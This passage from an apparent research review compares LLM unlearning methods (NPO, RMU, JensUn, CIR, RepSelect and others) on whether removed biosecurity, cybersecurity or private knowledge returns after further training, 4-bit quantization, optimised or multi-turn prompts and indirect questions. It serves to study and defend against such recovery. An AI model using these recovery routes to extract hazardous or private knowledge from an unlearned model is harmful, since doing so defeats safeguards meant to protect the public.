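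The ablations are more informative because the same judge scores every version. When Liao and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept the refusals, the score on forgotten subjects rose from 7.0 to 9.0, but the score on retained subjects fell from 4.2 to 2.9. The reasoning thus made the model refuse more selectively, which supports their explanation. Without the GradDiff part, the model scored 5.5 on forgotten subjects and 2.9 on retained ones. Without the reasoning and replies, it scored zero on both.

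However, Liao and colleagues describe TRU's reasoning as containing the underlying knowledge that the model should lose. The first part of the loss therefore makes text about that knowledge more likely, while the second part makes the original text less likely. To explain why a question is about a forbidden subject, the model also has to keep enough knowledge to recognise the subject. Its reply may be clear and polite, but it is closer to a reasoned refusal than to an admission of ignorance.

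## Which level best withstands later training, compression and hostile prompts?

Activation-based RMU withstands later training on unrelated tasks better than most text-based methods. Methods that only lower the likelihood of the forget texts, such as NPO, hold up somewhat better when the model is trained on the forget set again. Storing the weights at lower precision restores forgotten knowledge after NPO on some benchmarks but not on others. Results conflict on which method is safer against hostile prompts. Few of these tests include distribution-based methods.

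### Training on the forget set and on unrelated tasks

Fan and colleagues took models that had unlearned WMDP's biosecurity knowledge and trained them further, either for 100 steps on the forget set (unlearning had taken 125) or for 250 steps on a task with no biosecurity content. That task was solving school maths problems (GSM8K), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), or judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Only someone with suitable texts can do the first kind of training, but the second can happen by accident when a customer adapts the model to another job.

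On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on the forget set restored more knowledge than training on the other tasks. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted training on the forget set better than RMU, RR, ELM and DPO. Whether a loss acts on text, distributions or activations doesn't fully explain this split, because DPO is text-based like the three more resistant methods, and ELM is distribution-based. Those three methods only make the true text less likely, which also makes the model write worse. After training on unrelated tasks, the order could reverse, with RMU keeping multiple-choice accuracy lower than NPO did.

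Both effects appeared again on Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, where a low score means that the forgetting has lasted.

| Further change to the model | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Training on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Training on GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Training on MNLI | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Training on SST-2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Lower precision | 0.36 | 0.29 |

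NPO's advantage on the forget set matters little in practice if training on MNLI, which teaches no biology, restores just as much. The MNLI result is also better evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because a model trained on forget-set texts may partly be learning the knowledge again from those texts.

Fan and colleagues also tested versions of these methods designed to withstand later changes. Two add a term to NPO. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is used to find weights around which small changes hardly affect the forget loss, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to make forgetting persist across training tasks. Both made NPO more resistant to both kinds of training, and TAR was more resistant than plain RMU. RMU with latent adversarial training, which trains the model against attacks on its activations, gave no consistent improvement. The IRM result somewhat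 overstates the method's resistance, because its unlearning run already used GSM8K, one of the three unrelated tasks.

### JensUn breaks the pattern

Singh and colleagues ran a similar pair of tests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LPF, their set of little-known historical facts. The first used 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography and sport. The harder test used the 400 training questions from LPF's own retain set. The table shows the share of the facts each model could recall after 200 steps of unlearning and after further training. The original model could recall 76%. The last column is for models unlearned for 400 steps.

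| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After the retain set | After the retain set (400 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 53% | 53% |
| KL in both losses | 1% | 40% | 51% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% | 23% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% | 3% |

GradDiff and RMU behave here as Fan and colleagues would predict for unrelated training. JensUn doesn't fit that prediction, since its forget loss is text-based but almost none of the forgotten knowledge came back. The KL version trains the model towards the same refusal and returned to 40%, so the level of the loss can't explain JensUn's resistance. JensUn's learning rate was more than three times that of the KL version and may have moved the model further, which may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because GradDiff used the same rate and returned to 51%.

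The retain-set results are harder to reconcile with those of Fan and colleagues. Training on closely related material restored 51 points for GradDiff and only 12 for RMU, the reverse of the order that Fan and colleagues found with the forget set. Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

- **Content.** LPF's retain questions don't contain the forgotten answers, whereas Fan and colleagues trained on texts from the forgotten field itself. A model that is quick to relearn from those texts isn't necessarily one that related questions can jog.
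- **Format.** Both of Singh and colleagues' training sets consist of short questions with correct answers, like the test. This could teach a model to answer again when it has learned to refuse or to repeat tokens.
- **Amount.** Singh and colleagues trained for 600 steps on 16 examples each, having chosen the number of steps that recovered the most. That is 24 times as many examples as in Fan and colleagues' forget-set test.
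- **Scoring.** LPF counts the worst case over many rephrasings, while WMDP accuracy depends on a single choice.

The forget sets differ too, and a hundred separate facts may be easier to remove permanently than a whole field. Neither team ran the other's protocol, so we can't tell which of these differences matters most.

JensUn's lead also depends on how long unlearning runs. After 200 steps of unlearning and then training on the retain set, it was no better than RMU (23% against 24%). Doubling the unlearning steps lowered JensUn's figure to 3% but didn't help the other methods nearly as much.

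Singh and colleagues also retrained the JensUn model on part of the forget set. After 200 steps of training on two of the five topics, it answered 3 of the 60 questions on the other three, and after 1,000 steps it answered 9. In another run, they unlearned only the Salem witch trials, and training on 10 of the 20 questions recovered 1 of the other 10. These results are impressive, but no other method was tested this way, so they don't show whether JensUn would beat NPO under Fan and colleagues' protocol. Singh and colleagues tried NPO with SAM on LPF but couldn't get it to work well, and further training raised its score from 15% to 58%.

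### Lower precision

Developers often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, a step called quantization. This rounding can cancel small changes that unlearning made. Fan and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter half of MUSE and on WMDP.

| Score | NPO, full precision | NPO, 4-bit | RMU, full precision | RMU, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE knowledge, forget set (lower is better) | 2.10 | 30.30 | 24.44 | 8.16 |
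| MUSE knowledge, retain set (higher is better) | 55.31 | 48.79 | 59.55 | 25.84 |
| WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| MMLU after WMDP unlearning (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

At 8 bits the scores barely moved, apart from losses of two to four points on MUSE's retain set. At 4 bits, NPO's forget-set score on MUSE rose from almost nothing to 30. Compression had changed the model, but had not necessarily restored what it learned from the books, since a model retrained without them also scored about 30 in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments. RMU's forget-set score fell, but its retain-set score fell by more than half, so the compressed model had become worse at answering questions about Harry Potter rather than better at forgetting the books.

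Fan and colleagues conclude that removing particular content is less stable under compression than removing WMDP's knowledge. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that real-world facts from the original training can also return. They took the questions that a model failed after unlearning and measured the share it answered correctly after quantization. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share was 86% for gradient ascent, 82% for NPO and 59% for RMU. On two Qwen3 models, it was between 78% and 87% for gradient ascent and NPO, and below 30% for RMU.

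The size of the weight changes may matter more than where the knowledge came from. If unlearning moves each weight by less than one rounding step, the compressed model can be the same as a compressed copy of the original. Fan and colleagues' NPO run on WMDP had badly damaged the model, which suggests that it changed the weights more. A long JensUn run of 400 steps also survived compression, and the model still showed no knowledge of the LPF facts at either 8 or 4 bits.

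### Hostile prompts

Fan and colleagues also attacked their models with prompts optimised by automatic search. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted these better than RMU and RR. ELM had almost no resistance, while IDK+AP was almost unaffected. Across the methods, resistance to prompts was more closely associated with resistance to forget-set training than with resistance to unrelated training. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because forget-set material drives both attacks. They also suggest that the text-based methods do well because they damage the model's ability to write, which makes it harder to extract anything from it.

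Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, reached the opposite ranking. They tried several kinds of attack and kept the highest accuracy that any of them achieved on WMDP's biosecurity questions. They also wrote 100 "boundary" questions for each field, harmless but as technical as the dangerous ones.

| Model | Method | WMDP, no attack | WMDP, strongest attack | MMLU | Boundary questions |
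|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 69% | – | 60% | 100% |
| | RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| | ELM | 33% | 49% | 54% | 48% |
| | NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 36% |
| | SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 29% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 66% | – | 59% | 98% |
| | RMU | 32% | 36% | 58% | 47% |
| | ELM | 27% | 54% | 53% | 28% |
| | NPO | 25% | 52% | 42% | 26% |
| | SimNPO | 46% | 41% | 47% | 67% |

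Damage to the model alone doesn't seem to explain RMU's resistance to attack. On Llama, RMU reduced accuracy on harmless biology questions to about chance and cut the MMLU score by a third. SimNPO did about as much damage, yet attacks recovered far more of the knowledge it was meant to remove. On Zephyr, RMU kept the highest MMLU score and was still the most resistant.

The two studies probably tested RMU at very different strengths. Fan and colleagues' RMU model scored 60% on MMLU, while Diamant and colleagues' version on Llama scored 40%. The two NPO models were much closer, at 46% and 49%. The attacks also differed in their details. Any ranking of RMU and NPO against hostile prompts should therefore include how strongly each method was applied.

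Most of the successful attacks required access to the model's weights. Prompt-only attacks usually failed, with ELM on Zephyr as the main exception. Even harmless prompts worked on that model. Putting ordinary biology exam questions and their answers before the test question raised its WMDP accuracy from 27% to 56%. Putting harmless boundary questions first raised its accuracy on other boundary questions from 28% to 93%, so ELM had suppressed safe knowledge along with the dangerous kind.

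RMU was the least resistant to hostile prompts of four methods tested on TOFU. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote and revised prompts to attack another that had unlearned two authors. An attack counted as successful if a judge model scored the response's leakage above 0.2 out of 1. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against the model before unlearning. Yet NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had a forget quality of about 0.92 or more, far above TOFU's threshold.

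These rates probably overstate the leaks. The comparison has no retrained model as a baseline for correct guesses, and the paper's main example, that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, could be guessed from his name. A person who checked ten responses disagreed with the judge on three, including two false answers that the judge had counted as leaks. RMU's last place is consistent with Fan and colleagues' ranking, but RMU had also forgotten the least before the attacks began.

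Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases, with little difference between methods. Gupta and colleagues measured these leaks by word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference is in English, a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese would score close to zero, so the low rate is weak evidence that the knowledge doesn't carry over between languages.

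### Follow-up and indirect questions

Users can recover unlearned knowledge without hostile prompts. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) told models when they had answered a WMDP biosecurity question wrongly and let them try again. Guessing without repeating the first answer would score 50% over the two rounds. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 25% to 70% after NPO and from 25% to 59% after gradient ascent, but only from 27% to 32% after RMU. Merely asking the model to reconsider raised NPO's score to 48% and left RMU's at 27%. On Zephyr, the NPO model improved when told it was wrong, but hardly improved when asked to reconsider.

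Pan and Wang attribute RMU's stability more to rigidity than to real removal, because the RMU model changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told to. But another result favours RMU: when the model had to pick a different option, it chose the right one 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The NPO model chose the right one 60% of the time, even though it had lost most of its general ability and scored 28% on MMLU, so severe over-forgetting had not removed the biosecurity knowledge.

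RMU's rigidity does badly hurt the model's performance in conversation. The MMLU score of Llama with RMU fell from 55% to 23% after several turns about biosecurity, but rose to 61% after turns about sociology. Ling and colleagues had found the same kind of collapse after a single WMDP question. In Pan and Wang's test, the score was 22.95% whether the earlier questions were multiple-choice or open-ended, which suggests that the model was giving the same letter every time. A multiple-choice test can't detect leaks of any knowledge that remains in a model in that state.

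Indirect questions can also elicit a fact the model was meant to forget. Instead of asking for someone's nationality, a user might ask on which continent that person holds citizenship. Qian and colleagues built questions around six patterns of indirect reasoning and measured the percentage by which unlearning reduced the original accuracy on each. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO reduced accuracy by 72% on direct questions, but by only 31% on questions that require eliminating alternatives and 27% on those that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. RMU reduced accuracy by only 22% on direct questions but by 81% on elimination questions. On Qwen3-14B, RMU reduced accuracy on elimination questions by only 14%, so neither level is reliably better at blocking a particular kind of question.

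The tests also cover PALU, another distribution-based objective, which flattens the model's highest logits at the first tokens of an answer. On real-world facts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PALU cut accuracy by 93%, and no attack restored more than 13% of what the model had forgotten. But the model also lost half its score on a general reasoning test. On Qwen3-14B, attacks restored up to 62% of what the model had forgotten.

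### Private data

Phone numbers and addresses allow a cleaner test than biographies, because nobody can guess them from context. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people with random postcodes, social insurance numbers, birth years and blood types. They trained a model on these data, then used five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and training on substitute answers, to make it forget some of them. All five methods used text-based forget losses.

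After gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, the model typically answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense. An audit of its output scores, which requires access to the model itself, still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. The postcodes were random, so lucky guesses can't explain this result. Quantization recovered little of the private information, so a model can pass a compression test even when the audit can still recover nearly all of its forgotten postcodes. Hu and colleagues did not test an activation-based method, so it is unknown whether RMU would leave a similar trace.

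## Why can knowledge be recovered after all three kinds of objective?

Training can lower any of the three kinds of unlearning loss without erasing the knowledge from the weights. Recent work attributes the easy recovery to where in the model the weights change. On this view, all three kinds of loss mostly change directions that many texts share, and later training on related texts quickly reverses those changes. There is good evidence that the location of the changes matters, but the choice of loss still makes a difference.

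### Removal and suppression

An unlearning method can remove knowledge from a model's weights, or it can suppress the knowledge, so that the weights still contain it but the model doesn't express it. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intend. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and refusal training and RMU as suppression. But the survey also discusses evidence that many methods intended for removal behave like suppression.

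Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. They train an unlearned model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then test it on others that can't be guessed from the first group. If the model answers correctly again, the knowledge must still have been in its weights. For knowledge from the model's original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning with the methods available in 2024. The test can prove suppression but not removal, because a stronger attack might still recover the knowledge when this one fails.

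Knowledge can also be recovered from image classifiers after unlearning. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) located internal features specific to a forgotten class and strengthened them while the model ran, without retraining. This largely restored the model's ability to recognize the class for most of the 12 unlearning methods tested.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden activations, and a decoder, which turns them into output. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can remove almost all information about it from the output. But the information in the hidden activations has a lower bound that depends only on the backbone, so no change to the decoder can erase it. A model can therefore retain knowledge that its output no longer reveals. The proof doesn't establish that a particular method leaves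 the backbone unchanged, since most methods train both parts.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this question in a model small enough to measure directly. The model compresses many features into a shorter hidden vector and then reconstructs them. The experiment suppresses one feature by training only the decoder and its bias (a constant added to each output). Changing only the constant for that feature can then be enough to bring it back. Training could not change the hidden vector because the encoder, which computes it, was frozen. When the encoder is trained too, training to preserve the other outputs can weaken the suppressed feature's representation.

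### Directions that many texts share

The explanation based on location relies on principal components. Running the model on every forget-set text and recording one layer's activation for each token produces a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The first principal component is the direction in which this cloud is widest, and each later component is the widest direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance along a direction measures how widely the points spread in it. A few directions usually account for much of the total variance, while each of the thousands of others accounts for little.

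Wide directions tend to carry general content. In tests on WMDP's biosecurity facts, *RepSelect* found that some wide directions corresponded to words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and others to "the" and "in". Narrow directions often responded to details such as a particular strain of virus, but they could also respond to general facts. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three texts that scored highest on the 400th direction said only that the whooping-cough pathogen is a bacterium.

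Shared directions cause damage because of how a weight matrix learns. Let $a$ be the activation entering the matrix for one token and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta M = -\eta\, g\, a^{\top}.$$

The output for another prompt, with activation $a'$, then moves by $-\eta\,(a\cdot a')\,g$. If the two activations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, this output moves 90% as far as the training prompt's output. If the training step used only the part of $a$ at right angles to $a'$, the other prompt's output wouldn't move.

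Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this overlap for the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The update that unlearns it had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 0.16 with the update for the Russian version of the Paris sentence. Much of the update therefore affects the pattern "the capital of X is Y" instead of the fact about France. Later training on other sentences of this kind can repair the pattern and thereby restore the fact.

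### Filtering the update

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, removes the shared part before it reaches the weights. It subtracts the mean direction and the top principal components from both the activations $a$ (24 components) and the gradients $g$ (36), then computes the weight update from what is left. CIR works with any forget loss, so it allows a direct comparison between changing the location and changing the loss.

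In one such comparison on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 57% with representation rerouting (RR), the loss that turns activations away from their original direction. Adding the CIR filter to RR lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, to 44%. Keeping the filter but replacing RR with MLP Breaking lowered it by another 7 points, to 37%.

Sondej and Yang also followed 50 unlearning runs and tested each for relearning. Forgetting that occurred before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% persisted, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so the exact number means little, but the pattern fits the idea that relearning works by repairing damage to shared directions.

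*RepSelect*, a later paper by the same two researchers and a colleague, measures where existing methods make their changes. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it calculates what share of each weight update along the 400 widest forget-set directions lies along the 50 widest. An even spread would give 12.5%. The share was 33–41% for GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL, 34% for fine-tuning on the forgotten subject, and about 6% for the paper's own method. The measurement covers text-based methods and one distribution-based method, UNDIAL, but leaves out RMU because the version tested changes only one layer.

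The method, also called RepSelect, uses ordinary gradient ascent as its forget loss. It first trains a small temporary adapter on the forget set, so that the model openly shows the behaviour to be removed. It then adds up the gradients over the whole forget set without applying them, and finds the 512 strongest directions $v_i$ in this total, with strengths $\lambda_i$. For each activation, it shrinks the part along each of these directions:

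$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 strengths. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size. RepSelect does the same to the output gradients, so the direction's strength in the update falls from 10 to 0.1, while the weakest stays at 1. The strongest directions in ordinary gradient ascent thus become the weakest. RepSelect applies the filtered update once and discards the adapter.

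The comparison covers three models and five datasets, which include dangerous knowledge, facts about real people, abusive answers and flattery. For every method, unlearning stopped once the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models on ordinary Wikipedia text passed 0.01. After relearning, RepSelect's drop in answer probability was 4 to 40 times (median 10) as large as the drop from the best of five older methods.

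The figures for biosecurity on Llama-3.1-8B show what lies behind such ratios:

| Model | Answer probability before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Relative to the original model, NPO's drop was 2.3 points before relearning and 2.0 after, while RepSelect's was 14.0 before and 13.0 after. Both methods kept most of their drop, so RepSelect's advantage comes mainly from a much larger initial drop within the same limit on damage. Loosening the limit didn't help the older methods catch up. Even with a limit of 0.3, they all stayed above 11% after relearning, while RepSelect fell to 0.5%, but the RepSelect model lost much of its MMLU accuracy.

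The test on answers that encourage cruelty to animals is better evidence about durability. Older methods initially suppressed these answers about as much as RepSelect did, but relearning reversed nearly all of the effect. After relearning, RepSelect still reduced the probability by a modest 13% or so per token. Over a 50-token answer, that reduces the probability to about a thousandth of the original.

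Another experiment kept the forget loss fixed and confined the update to one band of directions at a time. Updates in narrower bands generally caused more forgetting, and less of the knowledge was recovered afterwards. On one combination of model and dataset, updates in the wide bands caused more forgetting at first, but that forgetting was less durable.

*RepSelect* argues that the narrow directions are specific to the forget set, but its variance figures don't support this. The ten widest directions contain 19.3% of the variance in forget-set activations and 4.5% of the variance in retain-set activations, a ratio of 4.3, compared with only 1.4 for directions 300 to 400. Forget texts therefore stand out more from retain texts in the wide directions, partly because the calculation picks directions in which the forget set varies most. Narrow directions are safer to change because retain texts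 vary so little along each of them.

### Why wide directions recover first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a theory of recovery. (They are a different team from the one that devised SAGO.) If a direction has variance $s^2$, the share of the unlearning change that $T$ steps of relearning undo is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c s^2 T},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training settings. With $cT = 1$, a direction with variance 3 recovers by 95% and one with variance 0.05 by only 5%. To reach 95%, the narrow direction would need 60 times as many steps.

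Suppose unlearning has moved a single row of weights by an amount $e$ along one principal component, and relearning minimises the squared error of the row's output. Texts that vary more along that component produce larger errors, and the gradient along it is $s^2 e$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the texts in that direction. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining change by $1-\eta s^2$, so after $T$ steps about $\exp(-\eta s^2 T)$ of it is left.

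Narrow directions may also be hard to recover because training on different texts changes them in different ways. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of a direction's variance that texts on the same topic share. In a batch of $B$ texts, the signal-to-noise ratio of the relearning gradient is about $\sqrt{B\rho/(1-\rho)}$. For 16 texts, this is 12 if $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.4 if $\rho = 0.01$. At the lower ratio, more training on related texts may not restore the old values.

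Xiao and colleagues use the chain rule to explain why unlearning changes the wide directions, whatever the loss. A loss at the output and a loss on an activation $h$ both change the weights that compute $h$ through the gradient $g = \partial \ell/\partial h$. For RMU, $g$ is proportional to $h - cu$, where $c$ is the length of RMU's target, so it varies wherever $h$ varies. For gradient ascent, $g$ is the error in the output probabilities passed back through the upper layers, and that error also depends on $h$. NPO multiplies the same gradient by a weight. By their lemma, in all these cases and for MLP Breaking, the size of $g^2$ along a wide direction is roughly proportional to that direction's variance. The unlearning change then follows the same proportions.

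The lemma doesn't include a distribution-based loss. Cross-entropy to a fixed target $q$ would enter the same way, with output error $p - q$ instead of $p - e_y$, but the lemma's other conditions would need checking for each target.

Some of those conditions are doubtful. The proof assumes that the model responds linearly to small weight changes, and that an update on one text moves the activations of every other text by the same vector. The overlap was 0.84 between Paris and Madrid but 0.08 between Paris and a sentence about diamond containing carbon, which contradicts the second assumption. For RMU, the proof also assumes that the target is small compared with the variance in the widest direction, but in Dang and colleagues' settings for Zephyr, the target was longer than the original activations, so it can't be small in this sense. The proof also requires the relearning texts to share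 the forget set's wide directions, which is plausible for texts on the same subject but not for all later training.

The measurements are stronger evidence than the proof. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent changed the widest directions most, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, with forget sets of different sizes, and with small adapters trained instead of all the weights.

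### Does changing the location make forgetting last?

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), applies the theory by removing the mean direction and the highest-variance principal components from the activations before computing an activation-based forget loss. Moving the activations along those directions then no longer lowers the loss. CIR instead filters the weight update, and the two methods can be combined. The table gives results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%. SAM is sharpness-aware minimization, which Fan and colleagues tested with NPO.

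| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 60.6% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
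| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

Without filtering, text-based NPO and the two activation-based losses all returned to within three points of the original model's score, which supports the claim that the level matters little on this test. The levels did differ on the biosecurity questions, where NPO returned to 67% and RMU to only 50%, but RMU's MMLU score had also fallen to 46%.

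MCU alone hardly improved RMU: accuracy after relearning fell from 54.6% to 53.9%, while MMLU dropped by 3.5 points. It did more on a dataset of historical dates, where accuracy after relearning fell from 64% to 55%. When added to RMU with CIR, MCU lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 43.3%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a loss restricted to narrow directions can still cause weight changes that move the wide ones, which probably explains why MCU did less for RMU without CIR. The table therefore supports filtering the update more strongly than it supports redirecting the loss alone.

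A control experiment tested whether removing the widest directions matters more than removing others. With MLP Breaking and CIR, removing the 32 widest directions from the loss gave an accuracy of 31.6% after relearning, compared with 36.9% for the next 32 and 37.6% for 32 random directions. Removing random directions gave about the same result as removing none. The models started from different accuracies, but MCU still helped when Xiao and colleagues compared runs that had forgotten equally well, lowering accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6%.

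Other results fit the theory less well. SAM doesn't select principal components, but in combination with CIR it did better than MCU on the cybersecurity questions and worse on the other two datasets. On biosecurity, leaving the mean direction out of the removed set raised accuracy after relearning from 26% to 35%, which was worse than not using MCU at all. The theory doesn't predict this effect because it concerns variance around the mean.

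The choice of loss still matters once the update is filtered. Under the same CIR filter, RMU returned to 50.5% and MLP Breaking to 37.2%, although both are activation-based. Sondej and Yang found that output-level losses with CIR stopped the model from recalling a dangerous answer but not from recognising it among multiple-choice options, while losses on activations prevented both. RepSelect succeeded with gradient ascent, but its main results measure the probability of the written answer, which tests recall, so they don't show whether gradient ascent also prevents recognition.

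How the model stores a fact may also affect whether it can be recovered. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, traced the internal pathways behind individual TOFU answers. Answers that depended on longer and deeper pathways were harder to forget with each of GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL. But they measured only how much the model forgot under each method, not how much later came back.

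JensUn is the main evidence that a different loss can make forgetting last without filtering, although Singh and colleagues trained it and the KL version at different learning rates. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, the share of a change that relearning undoes doesn't depend on the forget loss or the size of the change. Forgetting could still last better after a longer run, as it did with JensUn, if the longer run moves the activations further. For example, if relearning undoes 90% of a change, 1 remains of a change of size 10 and 3 remain of a change of size 30. The strength of an update would then matter as well as its location, which would contradict *RepSelect*'s conclusion that selectivity, not strength, makes unlearning last. Singh and colleagues don't report which directions JensUn changes. Applying *RepSelect*'s overlap measure to their models would show whether JensUn also avoids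 the wide directions or lasts for some other reason.
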